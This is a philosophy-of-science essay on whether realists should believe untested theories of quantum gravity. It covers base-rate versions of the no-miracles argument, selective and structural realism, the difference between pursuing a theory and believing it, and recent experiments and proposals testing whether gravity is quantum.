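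*The 'No Miracles Argument' Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that realists are defending only "well-established" theories, not current theories in general. Whether or not this restriction rescues the no-miracles argument, it excludes quantum gravity.

Dawid and Stephan Hartmann have tried to estimate the base rate from a field's record, and Nyström defends this approach in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?* (2025). If k is the chance that a false theory succeeds, the probability that a new theory is true must be at least its probability of success minus k. Suppose that 60% of the theories tested in a field have succeeded and that the next one is no different from the rest. If k is 0.05, the probability that the next theory is true is at least 0.55 before anyone tests it. Dyck thinks the prospects for a purely probabilistic no-miracles argument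 are dim in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (2023), but Nyström reports that even Dyck considers this kind of analysis perhaps the best option available.

Laudan's cases bear only indirectly on an untested theory here. If they persuade someone that k is 0.5, the theory's guaranteed minimum probability drops from 0.55 to 0.10. A field's good record would still be a reason to expect the next theory to succeed, but it would give little reason to expect that theory to be true. Florian Boge adds that five mutually exclusive candidates for quantum gravity can't each have a probability of 0.55. Nyström accepts the arithmetic and replies that if incompatible theories keep succeeding, the realist should give up the low value of k.

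### The price of a strict or a loose filter

A realist who dismisses the theory of humours because it made no successful novel predictions must apply the same standard to string theory. This standard lets realists keep believing in electrons despite Laudan's list of successful theories that turned out to be false, but it also rules out belief in any current theory of quantum gravity. Most realists accept this, but it is awkward for someone who regards string theory as nearly established.

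A realist who wants to believe untested theories could count broad explanatory scope, mathematical fertility or a lack of known rivals as success. String theory would then qualify, but so would Kelvin's knotted atoms, for their fertility, and minimal SU(5), for what it explained. Both would lengthen Laudan's list of successful but false theories. Suppose that 30% of theories are true, and that all the true theories and half the false ones meet this looser standard. A theory that met it would then have a probability of only 0.46 of being true, so a realist who believed every such theory would expect to be wrong more often than right.

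The dilemma is less severe for a realist who works with credences, because they can give different kinds of success different weights. In the example, novel predictions could raise credence in one theory from 0.3 to 0.90, while explanatory scope raised credence in another only to 0.46. But this realist must consider the failed speculations when deciding how much weight to give explanatory scope, and cannot describe the resulting credence as belief in strings.

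### Whether the past is a guide to present theories

It is unclear how much we can learn from Laudan's list, even about successful theories. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that the number of scientists and scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. The theories pessimists cite therefore come from a period that produced only about 5% of all scientific work. He thinks the best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have hardly changed, and that we should expect them to last.

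Brad Wray answers that someone could have said the same in 1890 about the theories of the previous sixty years, shortly before physics changed radically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that general relativity has much better evidence than the crystalline spheres ever had, so the two were never equally likely to be overturned. That seems right, but the reply relies on evidence rather than the quantity of research. Physicists have published on quantum gravity for decades without testing any of the candidate theories, so the growth of science does not by itself support them.

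Elay Shech makes a more basic criticism, drawing on John Norton's view that no induction is good merely because of its form. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that the rest will too, because samples of a chemical element normally have the same melting point. But we can infer very little about other waxes from a few samples that melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. Shech argues that no background fact lets us generalise over scientific theories as we do over bismuth. Narrower inductions may still work, for example in some areas of medical research.

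On this view, physicists have reason to expect general relativity to fail because its own equations give infinite curvature inside black holes, not because caloric theory failed. That evidence is specific to general relativity and would be just as strong if every other theory in history had survived.

### Whether spacetime could go the way of the ether

General relativity would be an alarming addition to Laudan's list, because it meets any criterion a realist could reasonably propose for which theories count. Realists who take it at face value usually believe that spacetime exists in its own right. One reason, given by Lam and Wüthrich, is that the theory allows universes that contain no matter but differ in their geometry, so spacetime can't just be a set of relations between material bodies.

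They also think that the major approaches to quantum gravity do without fundamental spacetime, although a few philosophers disagree. If one of these theories turned out to be right, spacetime might be discarded as caloric and the ether were. This version of the pessimistic argument relies on a possible future change of theory, and it raises the question of whether a theory that has passed no tests can undermine one that has passed a great many.

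Lam and Wüthrich answer that philosophers should interpret each theory on its own terms. Someone working with general relativity can be a realist about spacetime, and someone working with a quantum theory of gravity can deny that spacetime is fundamental, without contradicting themselves. They add that the threat is conditional, because contradicting a well-confirmed theory takes correspondingly strong reasons and no theory of quantum gravity yet supplies them. If physicists did confirm a theory without spacetime, realists would have to admit that they had been wrong, but they run that risk with every theory.

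The advice to interpret theories separately is sensible but limited, because there is only one world and a person who wants to know whether spacetime is fundamental needs one answer. Lam and Wüthrich concede that realists must eventually compare the theories and decide what to believe overall.

The claim that the threat is conditional holds for disbelief but not for loss of confidence. In the earlier example with five rival candidates, a person had a credence of at least 0.56 that spacetime is not fundamental, and so can have at most 0.44 that it is. The candidates have therefore lowered confidence in a claim of general relativity without passing any test. The numbers are invented, but anyone who takes these candidates seriously will lose some confidence in that claim.

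An untested theory can cast doubt on whether spacetime is fundamental without breaking the rule about needing strong reasons, because the evidence for general relativity never supported the claim that it is. A pulsar's orbit should shrink at the same rate whether spacetime is fundamental or arises from something else that behaves like it at large scales. By contrast, no untested theory can undermine the discovery that clocks tick more slowly closer to the ground, because that discovery would refute any theory that implied otherwise. An unconfirmed theory can therefore undermine a confirmed one only on points that the confirming evidence leaves open.

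Something can exist without being fundamental. Temperature is real, although no single molecule has one. Lam and Wüthrich defend spacetime functionalism, the view that a theory recovers spacetime if its basic structures do what spacetime does, such as fix distances, durations and relative locations. They have argued that the structures of loop quantum gravity can fix relative locations, and have sketched how causal set theory might recover distances. Some recovery of this kind is essential because every measurement happens at some place and time. A theory that allowed for neither could hardly have evidence in its favour.

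David Yates objects that functionalism faces a dilemma. If the basic structures match our descriptions of spacetime, they are spatiotemporal after all, and if they don't, functionalism can't connect them to spacetime. Lam and Wüthrich reply that the match is only partial and that many arrangements of the same ingredients would produce nothing like spacetime. This reply is reasonable. Carbon atoms form diamond in one arrangement and soot in another, so we don't infer from diamond that the atoms themselves are hard and transparent.

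A partial recovery would not have satisfied Laudan, who held that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if everything the old theory posits also appears in the new one. Relativity could never reproduce the old claims about the ether's density, because it contains no ether. A functionalist also has to explain why the ether doesn't survive, given that the electromagnetic field now plays its role of carrying light.

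Physicists believed much more about the ether than that it carried light. They thought it had a density, a mechanical structure and a state of rest, and no such medium exists. General relativity also describes more than what spacetime does, since it represents spacetime as perfectly smooth at every scale. If experiments confirm a theory without fundamental spacetime, that description will have been false, but distances and durations will still exist. General relativity would then be in a much better position than the theory of caloric.

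### Believing only what is likely to survive

Selective realists such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos try to avoid such disappointments by believing only the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound needs the assumption that compressed air warms up faster than the heat can escape. Its success was never a reason to believe in caloric, because the calculation doesn't need heat to be a fluid.

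Vickers turns this into a rule that realists should not commit themselves to an assumption if something weaker that follows from it would yield the same successful predictions. Applied to general relativity, the rule favours believing that spacetime has roughly the geometry Einstein described at the scales physicists have tested, but not that spacetime is fundamental, because none of the theory's successful predictions depends on that. Quantum gravity therefore poses little threat to a careful selective realism.

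Kyle Stanford complains that realists use hindsight to identify the parts of a theory responsible for its success, crediting the parts that current science has kept. Psillos replies that scientists can find the source of a theory's success without knowing what will replace it. Newton's theory, for example, explained 531 seconds of arc per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit by the pull of the other planets, and astronomers knew which part of the theory produced that result. The reply works for many individual calculations but is less reassuring about assumptions so basic that nobody notices them, such as the former assumption that light needs a medium.

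Vickers also worries that his rule may have no natural stopping point, because one can keep weakening an assumption until only its mathematics is left. That is roughly the starting point of structural realism, which John Worrall revived in 1989, following Henri Poincaré. Fresnel's theory implies that light striking glass head-on reflects a fraction ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of its intensity, where n is the refractive index of the glass. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the fraction is about 4%. Maxwell's theory gives the same equation, but it treats light as vibrations in an electromagnetic field rather than in an ether. Structural realists conclude that Fresnel was right about how the quantities are related, even though he was wrong about what was vibrating.

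Structural realists can expect Einstein's equations to survive as an approximation. But Lam and Wüthrich, who favour a structural realism about general relativity, take the relevant structure to be a network of spatial and temporal relations between events. If quantum gravity replaced those relations with others, part of the structure would be lost too. A structural realist could retreat to purely abstract structure and claim only that some things stand in some relations that yield the right observations. Max Newman objected in 1928 that such a claim is true of almost any world that has enough things in it and in which the observations come out right. The view then amounts to little more than belief in empirical adequacy.

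Porter Williams defends a version of selective realism that draws on physics. Physicists now regard their best theories as effective theories, which are accurate down to a certain scale and should fail below it. When they treat general relativity this way, the relative quantum correction to Newton's law of gravity at a distance r is roughly the square of the ratio of the Planck length to r, or about 10⁻⁷⁰ at one metre. They can also use a set of techniques called the renormalisation group to work out which features of a theory hardly depend on what happens at much shorter distances. Williams proposes that realists should believe in those features. This would answer Stanford's complaint, since physicists can do the calculations before they know what the next theory is.

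Laura Ruetsche objects that the calculations cover only theories that physicists already know how to write down, typically other quantum field theories. Within that range, they show that certain features would stay the same if the short-distance physics were different, but the true successor may lie outside it. Her objection is especially strong for quantum gravity, because a theory without fundamental spacetime might have no short-distance physics to vary.

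Any successor to current theories will still have to agree with the measurements physicists have already made, so the objection does not threaten the predictions of current theories. It does weaken the guarantee that the successor will keep the things current theories describe. Effective realism does not support string theory, whether or not the objection succeeds. If the features we can measure hardly depend on what happens at the Planck scale, we can't learn whether there are strings at that scale by measuring those features.

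Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, argues from the history of physics for the more modest prediction that later theories will continue to refine earlier ones. He treats a theory as a way of sorting regions of spacetime into groups that are alike in the observable respects it describes. One theory refines another if it draws all the same distinctions and perhaps more, just as sorting coins by value and year refines sorting them by value alone. He thinks this optimistic induction can coexist with the pessimistic one, since physicists could keep changing their minds about what exists without losing any of these distinctions.

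If Gyenis is right, whatever replaces general relativity will preserve the observable differences that general relativity describes. A constructive empiricist would welcome that, but it gives a realist no reason to believe in any unobservable posit. Gyenis defines the sorting in terms of regions of spacetime, so a theory without fundamental spacetime would have to recover such regions before anyone could make the comparison. His induction is about the theories that physicists go on to adopt, which may not include string theory or loop quantum gravity.

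## Working with a theory without believing it

Physicists have to choose what to work on long before anyone knows which theory is right. Someone who suspends judgement about string theory can still spend a career on it, try out assumptions that have no evidence behind them, or work out what the world would be like if the theory were true. These activities require less evidence than belief does, but each has its own standard. Work on a theory should be likely to yield enough to justify the effort. Someone who tries out an unsupported assumption should have a purpose and be open about the missing evidence. A claim about what the world would be like if a theory were true should follow from the theory.

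### Reasons to pursue a theory

New theories usually have less evidence behind them than established ones. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, no new theory could gather support. In *Scientific Promise*, a survey of the debate, Fischer (2026) traces the usual solution to Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working on it). In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) start from Achinstein's description of pursuing a hypothesis, which includes making it precise, applying it to new areas and testing its consequences, but not believing it or even thinking it probable.

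Laudan's example was Dalton's atomic theory. Chemists already had a theory of elective affinities, which held that some elements bond more readily with certain others. That theory had a century of support, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in definite proportions, which gave chemists a programme of measurements. Laudan thought it always rational to pursue the approach that is solving problems fastest, even if another has solved more in total.

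Fischer objects to Laudan's rule because a brand-new theory has no record to measure and because the result depends on the period one looks at. String theory, for example, advanced quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, but Dawid describes a significant slowdown over the last 20 years. The rule doesn't specify which period to use.

Duerr and Fischer instead compare the expected benefits of a project with its costs, an idea they take from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose a speculative project has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units, and a safe project has a 90% chance of a result worth 4. If each costs 2 units, the expected gain is 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3 for the speculative project and 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6 for the safe one. The speculative project is the better choice even though it will probably fail. Duerr and Fischer don't think scientists can usually assign such numbers,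 but the example shows why a theory can be worth pursuing even when belief in it isn't warranted.

### String theory and cosmic inflation as pursuits

In *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, Cabrera argues that much of the dispute over string theory comes from confusing pursuing a theory with believing it. People can't believe a theory at will, but they can decide to work on it. It would be irrational to believe both general relativity and quantum theory in their present forms, because they are inconsistent with each other, yet physicists rightly work on both.

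Cabrera recasts Dawid's three arguments for string theory's viability as reasons to pursue it. If physicists have no other serious candidate, they have an obvious reason to keep working on string theory. Loop quantum gravity weakens this argument much less than it weakens Dawid's version, because physicists can pursue both theories. String theory's similarities to earlier successes suggest that methods that worked before may work again. Its unexpected explanations indicate how much physicists would gain if it were right.

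Cabrera also argues that explanatory scope is a reason to pursue a theory, not to believe it. Newton's theory of gravity covers everything that Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion cover, and more. If we ignore the small corrections Newton's theory makes to those laws, it implies them, so it can't be more probable than they are, yet scientists prefer it. But this argument compares Newton's theory only with its own consequences. Scope can still be evidence for one rival theory over another, as the matching estimates of dark matter are.

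Wolf and Duerr (2023), in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation*, ask why cosmologists were right to take up cosmic inflation in the early 1980s, about twenty years before observations began to support it. One attraction was that it explained why space is so nearly flat on the largest scales. Without inflation, any curvature becomes more noticeable as the universe expands. For space to look as flat as it does today, the density of the universe in its first minutes must have matched a critical value to about one part in 10¹⁶. Cosmologists measure the departure from flatness by

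Ω_k = k/(aH)²

where k is a constant, a is the scale of the universe and H is its rate of expansion. During inflation H stays almost constant while a grows exponentially. If a grows by a factor of 10²⁶, Ω_k shrinks by a factor of 10⁵², so space ends up nearly flat from almost any starting point.

Wolf and Duerr count the depth of such explanations as a sign of promise, along with a theory's power to unify, increase understanding and make new predictions. They argue that a theory with these virtues would be so valuable if true that it is worth investigating, but they don't infer that it is likely to be true.

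They also usually expect a theory worth pursuing to allow at least rough tests. String theory does worse by this standard than inflation, which implied a pattern in the background radiation that satellites could measure. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) gives testing even more weight. It defends work on particle-physics models that lack elegance and simplicity, arguing that they suit the current experimental situation, and warns that theories about energies beyond experimental reach offer little prospect of empirical progress.

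The philosopher Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can rank long-term projects. He cites studies suggesting that reviewers' scores predict a project's success to some degree over less than five years, but not over longer periods. He concludes that choosing between projects with no practical deadline, such as tests of Hawking radiation, is a matter of taste. Fischer replies that such projects have deadlines too, since a field that delays its next experiment may have nothing on which to train young scientists. This reply shows that timing matters, but not that anyone can tell which project will succeed. That uncertainty is a good reason to divide effort among several theories of quantum gravity.

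### Whether reasons for pursuit are reasons for belief

Dawid accepts that physicists can have good reasons for working on a theory other than its viability. A young physicist may choose a popular theory to improve their job prospects, or a neglected one for the chance to lead a new field. It may also be efficient to develop an existing idea before looking for others. But these considerations often conflict, and they are decisive only if the alternatives are about equally promising. He therefore thinks the strongest reasons for working on a theory are reasons to think it viable.

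Dawid adds that fundamental physics aims at knowledge. Medical researchers may care about a hypothesis only because it could lead to a cure. But knowing that a comet impact probably killed the dinosaurs is valuable in itself, even without conclusive proof, and he thinks knowing that string theory is probably viable would be equally valuable.

Cabrera rejects the rule that a theory is worth pursuing only if its probability is above some threshold, such as 0.1, because scientists reasonably work on theories they know to be false. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom is a common example of a useful but inconsistent theory, and some models of how the oceans take up heat assume that the water is infinitely deep.

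Both are partly right. In the earlier calculation, the speculative project is worth pursuing if its chance of success is above 2%. Probability therefore matters, as Dawid says, but the threshold depends on the stakes and can be far lower than belief requires. The relevant probability is also that the work will lead to something valuable, which may be a different theory. Bohr's theory was wrong about electrons, but working on it helped physicists develop quantum mechanics. So evidence that a theory is viable is a reason to pursue it, but a theory can be worth pursuing even if it probably isn't viable.

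Dawid has observed string theorists recently emphasizing that their theory is worth pursuing. This is easier to defend than the claim that the theory is correct, but it doesn't show how likely they think the theory is to be true. A physicist with a credence of 0.9 in string theory and one with a credence of 0.05 could both sincerely say it.

### When speculation is legitimate

In *Scientific Speculation* (2019), Achinstein describes speculating as introducing assumptions without knowing that there is evidence for them. Whether string theory is a speculation then depends on what counts as evidence. If any fact that raises a theory's probability is evidence for it, a physicist who is rightly persuaded by the no-alternatives argument is no longer speculating. According to Schindler's review of Achinstein's book *Speculation*, Achinstein prefers a stricter definition, on which a fact is evidence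 for a hypothesis only if an explanatory connection between them is more likely than not. By that definition, supporters of string theory are still speculating if its probability is 0.1.

Achinstein rejects several common views about when speculation is legitimate. Newton said he did not invent hypotheses, but he sometimes did. William Whewell and Karl Popper allowed scientists to speculate if they then tested their speculations. Achinstein objects that this gives no guidance about how soon the tests must come, which is the main difficulty with a theory that has gone untested for decades. He also rejects Paul Feyerabend's view that scientists may speculate without any constraints. Achinstein himself thinks the standard depends on the speculator's aims and on what they are in a position to know. Schindler complains, with some justification, that Achinstein never makes the standards clear.

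In 1875 Maxwell defended the molecular theory of gases while admitting that he had no experimental proof of it. *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove* (Achinstein 2010) takes this as its main example and reconstructs what Maxwell called his "method of physical speculation". Maxwell began with reasons to believe in molecules that did not depend on how much the theory would explain. Experiments on friction had shown that heat was energy, not caloric. A body gives off heat even when it is still, so he reasoned that the energy must come from the motion of parts too small to see. He expected those parts to obey the ordinary laws of motion, which had already succeeded in astronomy and the study of electricity.

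Maxwell then used the theory to explain what scientists already knew about gases. He started from an equation that Rudolf Clausius had derived from the laws of motion:

pV = ⅔T − ⅔ΣΣ(½Rr)

Here p is the pressure of a gas, V is its volume and T is the total kinetic energy of its molecules (not its temperature). R is the force between two molecules, r is the distance between them, and the double sum covers every pair. If the molecules hardly affect one another, the last term is negligible and pV depends only on the kinetic energy. At a fixed temperature the kinetic energy is fixed, so halving the volume doubles the pressure, which is Boyle's law. The last term allows for the small departures from this law that experimenters had found in real gases.

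Some of Maxwell's assumptions had no such support. Achinstein points out that Maxwell had no reason to believe that molecules were spherical or exerted forces by contact, but argues that these assumptions were still worth considering. Maxwell could therefore be justified in believing in molecules while only speculating about their shape.

String theorists can offer some of what Maxwell offered. They extend quantum principles that have worked elsewhere, and they can derive Einstein's equations at low energies. But they have nothing like the friction experiments, which gave Maxwell an independent reason to think that bodies had moving parts too small to see.

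Critics say Achinstein's definition of speculation covers too much. Schindler notes that someone who knows nothing of the evidence for man-made climate change would count as speculating about it, when they are merely ignorant. Achinstein also counts as speculation an imaginary fluid that Maxwell used in 1855 as a mathematical aid for studying magnetic fields. Haufe (2019), in a review of *Speculation*, replies that saying this fluid lacks evidence makes no more sense than saying Hamlet's noble birth does. One could meet both objections by limiting speculation to claims that someone puts forward as possibly true and for which no one in their field knows of good evidence. The claim that particles are strings would still count as speculation.

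### Supposing that a theory is true

Presuppositional scientific realism is Lam and Wüthrich's name for asking what the world would be like if a theory were true. It differs from belief in the theory because its conclusions are conditional. Someone could be almost certain that if causal set theory is true, spacetime consists of separate events, and still have a credence of only 0.05 in the theory. The near-certainty is about what the theory implies, which one can learn by studying the theory without doing experiments.

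Lam and Wüthrich ask what realists would have to accept, and what they would have to explain, if a theory of quantum gravity without fundamental spacetime turned out to be right. They argue that realists can choose interpretations of quantum mechanics and general relativity that treat space or spacetime as basic, but would not have that choice with such a theory. Realists would instead have to recover spacetime from the theory's basic structures. Supposing that a theory is true can therefore reveal work that physicists must do before they can test it, but cannot provide evidence for it.

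Arroyo and de Ronde (2022), in *Realistic from Far but Far from Realism*, argue that scientific realism has been weakened so much that it is no longer realism. Their example is quantum mechanics, in which a particle can be in a combination of several states although a measurement finds only one. The philosopher Tim Maudlin traced the problem to three conflicting assumptions: that the quantum state describes a system completely, that it always changes according to a linear equation such as Schrödinger's, and that measurements have definite results. Interpretations differ in which assumption they give up, and they describe very different worlds but make the same, or nearly the same, predictions. According to Arroyo and de Ronde, realists take a theory that anti-realists regard as a tool for prediction and add one of these descriptions to it, which they can choose only on faith.

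Their complaint is about realism towards a well-tested theory, but it seems even more damaging to a realist who doesn't believe the theory at all. Van Fraassen also reads theories literally, so he could ask what the world would be like if string theory were true while suspending judgement about whether it is. He need not disagree with Lam and Wüthrich about any untested theory.

This is a fair point about the name but a weak objection to the stance, because Lam and Wüthrich themselves say that realism about quantum gravity would be premature. Neither they nor van Fraassen would believe an untested theory, but if it passed its tests, they would believe what it implied about unobservable things and he would see no need to. Arroyo and de Ronde's criticism would matter more after a successful test. If the theory then had several interpretations, as string theory's dual descriptions suggest it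 might, a realist would need a reason to believe one of them over the others.

### From "worth working on" to "probably true"

People often slip from saying that a theory is worth working on to saying that it is probably true. Cabrera blames ambiguous words such as "trust", "viable" and "well-established". A physicist who trusts string theory may think it is true, or may only be committed to working on it. Wolf and Duerr find a similar slip when Roger Penrose, discussing inflation, moves from whether the motivations for the theory are valid to what reason there is to believe it.

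Continued work on a theory can also be mistaken for belief in it, since a physicist can work on a theory without believing it. Cabrera quotes Woit, who is surprised that leading string theorists have not abandoned a theory without predictions and says that they "choose to believe that the theory must be true".

Confusion of this kind explains only part of the dispute. Cabrera notes that at the Munich conference Dawid explicitly called his arguments reasons to believe string theory, not just to pursue it. Dawid and his critics therefore disagree about the evidence, even when both sides use their words carefully.

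An author can slip between two meanings of a word like "viable", which may mean "probably true" or "worth working on". A reader can spot this by substituting each phrase for the word and checking which version the author's reasons support. For example, an author might write that string theory is the most viable route to a unified physics, so we must get used to living in ten dimensions. If the reasons for calling it viable are that it is well developed and has few competitors, they may justify further work, but the claim about ten dimensions needs evidence that the theory is true.

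Another sign is that an author drops the "if". They may write that if string theory is right, space has extra dimensions, and a few pages later refer to the extra dimensions as though physicists had found them.

### What the speaker would bet, build on or teach

If someone's words leave their attitude to a theory unclear, we can ask what they would bet on it. A person with a credence of 0.1 in string theory should be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the theory is true. There may never be a way to settle such a bet, so the person has to imagine that a reliable judge will announce the answer tomorrow. The price they would pay may have little to do with how many years they have spent working on the theory.

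Another test of whether physicists believe a theory is what they would rely on it for. Engineers rely on relativity when they correct the clocks on navigation satellites, which would otherwise gain about 38 microseconds a day. A string theorist who uses one result of the theory to derive another risks much less, because they can give up both results together. They would show belief more clearly by relying on strings for something outside the research programme that would fail if strings didn't exist.

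Finally, one can ask what they would teach as fact. A lecturer can teach the mathematics of string theory without telling students that the world is made of strings. But an anonymous reviewer of Cabrera's paper complained that a generation of young physicists had learned to believe that string theory describes the world. A physicist believes the theory if they would tell students that electrons are vibrating strings as plainly as that water is made of molecules. Even an enthusiastic physicist is pursuing the theory without believing it if they would pay only 10 cents for the ticket, rely on strings for nothing outside their research and always add "if the theory is right".

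## A worked assessment of quantum gravity, claim by claim

Carlo Rovelli and Geoff Penington have bet Jonathan Oppenheim, at odds of 5,000 to 1 and for token stakes, that gravity is quantum. Taken at face value, those odds imply a credence of at least 5,000/5,001, or about 0.9998. Offering such odds on string theory would be reckless, because it implies much more than that gravity is quantum.

"Quantum gravity" covers several claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on another. The best supported is that gravity is quantum at all, followed by the claim that weak gravitational waves consist of gravitons. The claims that particles are strings, or that space comes in discrete pieces, have much less support.

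### The argument that gravity must be quantum

If gravity is quantum, the gravitational field can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, as electrons and light can. A heavy object in a superposition of two places would then produce a superposition of two gravitational fields. If gravity is classical, the field always has one definite value at each point, though that value may be partly random.

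For decades many physicists thought that logic alone ruled out classical gravity. In 1977 Kenneth Eppley and Eric Hannah imagined bouncing a classical gravitational wave off a quantum particle. A quantum wave with a short wavelength λ must carry a large momentum, h/λ, but a classical wave could have a short wavelength and hardly any momentum. If the encounter collapses the particle's wave function and leaves it in a definite place, the wave has located the particle precisely while barely disturbing its momentum, which violates either the uncertainty principle or the conservation of momentum.

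If there is no collapse, the scattered wave carries information about the shape of the particle's wave function. An experimenter with one of two entangled particles, whose states are linked at any distance, could then use gravitational waves to tell whether someone had just measured the other. That would allow faster-than-light signals.

Nick Huggett and Craig Callender objected in 2001 that the argument assumes measurements collapse wave functions, which several interpretations of quantum mechanics deny. Mattingly, in *Why Eppley and Hannah's Experiment Isn't*, showed that nobody could carry out the experiment. One obstacle, reported in *Measurement Analysis and Quantum Gravity* (Albers, Kiefer and Reginatto, 2008), is that the detector would have to be so massive that it would lie inside its own black hole. *The Necessity of Quantizing Gravity* (2015) proposes a modified version that avoids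 this problem, but it needs a stable charged particle several orders of magnitude lighter than the electron, and no such particle seems to exist.

Kent (2018), in *Simple Refutation of the Eppley-Hannah argument*, points out that Huggett and Callender's objection may not trouble someone who accepts collapse. His own, simpler objection is that gravity might respond only to the local quantum state, which reflects a distant measurement only once light has had time to arrive from it. The experimenter's gravitational waves would then reveal nothing about the measurement before that time, so no signal would travel faster than light.

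The consistency argument therefore fails as a proof, although it does show that classical gravity can't respond to quantum matter in just any way. In 1981 Don Page and C. D. Geilker tested one such response by using radioactive decays to decide where to put lead weights near a torsion balance, a bar that twists under tiny forces. If wave functions never collapse and classical gravity responds to the average over all possibilities, the balance should have responded to an average of the possible arrangements, but it responded only to the arrangement the experimenters saw.

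### Oppenheim's classical alternative

In Oppenheim's theory, spacetime stays classical and matter is quantum. A classical field that responded exactly to a particle's position would reveal where the particle was and so destroy any superposition of positions. Oppenheim avoids this by making the field's response partly random. *Testing classical-quantum gravity with geodesic deviation* (2026) identifies the theory's central feature as a trade-off between this randomness and decoherence (the loss of superpositions), in which the gravitational field must fluctuate more if superpositions last longer.

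The trade-off implies a minimum amount of noise. Braccini, Panella and colleagues (2026), in *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime*, write it as a rule for each length scale. In suitable units, if L is the strength of the decoherence and W is the size of the fluctuations, then W × L must be at least 1. The total disturbance to matter is

D = L + cW

where c depends on the strength of gravity and on the length scale. Since W is at least 1/L, D is at least L + c/L. Making L smaller makes the second term larger, and the sum can never fall below 2√c. Every massive object should therefore jitter slightly, however well an experimenter shields it.

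This is a distinctive prediction, and an experiment with low enough noise could in principle refute it. Oppenheim's theory is as unconfirmed as string theory, but it is easier to test. Because it offers an alternative that looks consistent, anyone who thinks gravity is quantum needs evidence for that view.

### The entanglement test

In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and independently Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed a test based on an idea of Richard Feynman's. An experimenter would put two small masses side by side, each in a superposition of two places, and let only gravity act between them. If the masses became entangled, gravity would have caused the entanglement.

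Each combination of places has its own gravitational energy. Quantum mechanics turns that energy into a phase, a shift in the timing of the wave function:

φ = GM²t/(ħd)

where M is each mass, t is the time they spend together and d is the distance between them. Aziz and Howl (2025), in *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement*, quote the figures for Bose's version as masses of about 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms, superpositions about 0.1 millimetres wide, a closest distance of 0.2 millimetres and a time of about two seconds. If everything lies along one line, the four combinations put the masses 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 millimetres apart, and the phases are about 0.63, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.32.

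If each mass picked up only its own phase, the largest and smallest phases would have the same sum as the two middle ones. Instead, the sums are 0.95 and 0.84. The difference of about 0.1 can't come from either mass alone, and it entangles the pair.

A single gas molecule can destroy the effect by revealing where a mass is, so Bose's version needs a pressure of about 10⁻¹⁵ pascals, roughly 10⁻²⁰ of an atmosphere. The experimenters must also keep electrical forces between the masses from overwhelming gravity.

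### What entanglement would show

The case for the test rests on a theorem from quantum information theory. If two people can each manipulate only their own particle and exchange ordinary messages, they can never entangle the particles. A classical gravitational field seems able to transmit only the equivalent of such messages, so if gravity entangled two masses, it apparently could not be classical.

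Aziz and Howl challenged this conclusion by treating the masses as excitations of a quantum field, as particle physicists do. In their calculation, a classical gravitational field lets virtual matter particles (brief disturbances of the matter field) carry quantum information between the masses. The effect depends on mass and time differently from the phase in Bose's proposal. Doubling the masses at a fixed size multiplies that phase by 4 but Aziz and Howl's effect by 64. For ytterbium spheres with the masses and times Bose suggested, their formula gives about 10⁻²⁵, compared with a phase of 0.63. The effect becomes significant only near the Planck mass, about 10⁻⁸ kilograms, and they accept that it poses no problem for near-future experiments like Bose's.

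Several physicists replied within weeks. Diósi (2025), in *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized matter fields*, argues that an exact calculation gives no entanglement, so the approximate calculation must be wrong. *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement* (2025) reaches the same result and adds that matter, not gravity, would carry any entanglement in the model. *Classical Gravity Cannot Mediate Entanglement by Local Means* (2025) argues that using quantum field theory does not avoid the information-theoretic result.

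Di Biagio (2025), in *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality*, finds no proven error in Aziz and Howl's calculation. He thinks the early replies overlook the rest of the matter field, which could carry the entanglement between the two masses. His more general point does not depend on who is right. The theorem assumes that the two masses affect each other only by interacting in turn with a separate third system, the gravitational field. This requirement differs from the rule that nothing travels faster than light.

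Physicists can write the equations of electromagnetism so that charges interact only through a field, or so that charges also act on each other directly. Both versions give the same predictions and neither allows signals faster than light, yet the theorem's assumption about taking turns holds only in the first. The same is true of weak gravity. An experiment therefore can't establish the assumption, and without it the theorem doesn't rule out classical gravity.

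One well-known classical theory even predicts entanglement. Diósi and Roger Penrose independently developed a model in which gravity causes wave functions to collapse, and other physicists have since shown that it can entangle masses that are close enough together. Di Biagio concludes that merely detecting entanglement would rule out only Oppenheim's theory among those still viable. *Operational Limits of Gravity-Mediated Entanglement* (2026) likewise warns that detection would not settle every question about hybrid or classical theories.

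This matters less for credence than for proof, because the theories predict different changes in entanglement over time. If gravity is quantum, the entanglement at first grows in proportion to time. In Aziz and Howl's calculation it grows with the square of time, and in the Diósi–Penrose model it levels off and then slowly fades. An experiment that measured these changes could strongly favour one theory over the others, as most tests in physics do, without ruling out every conceivable classical theory.

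### Where the experiments stand

As of late 2026, nobody has detected entanglement caused by gravity. Experimenters are approaching the necessary conditions from two directions, one of which is to measure gravity between smaller masses. In November 2026, a team led by Shan-Qing Yang measured the pull between two silicon wafers of 7.6 milligrams each, the smallest pair of masses so far. The team mounted 16 wafers on a wheel that turned once every ten minutes, so that the pull on a test wafer rose and fell regularly (Starr 2026, *Scientists Measure Gravitational Pull Between The Smallest Objects Yet*). The calculated force at the closest point was 471 attonewtons (billionths of a billionth of a newton). The team's value for Newton's constant had an uncertainty of 5.3%.

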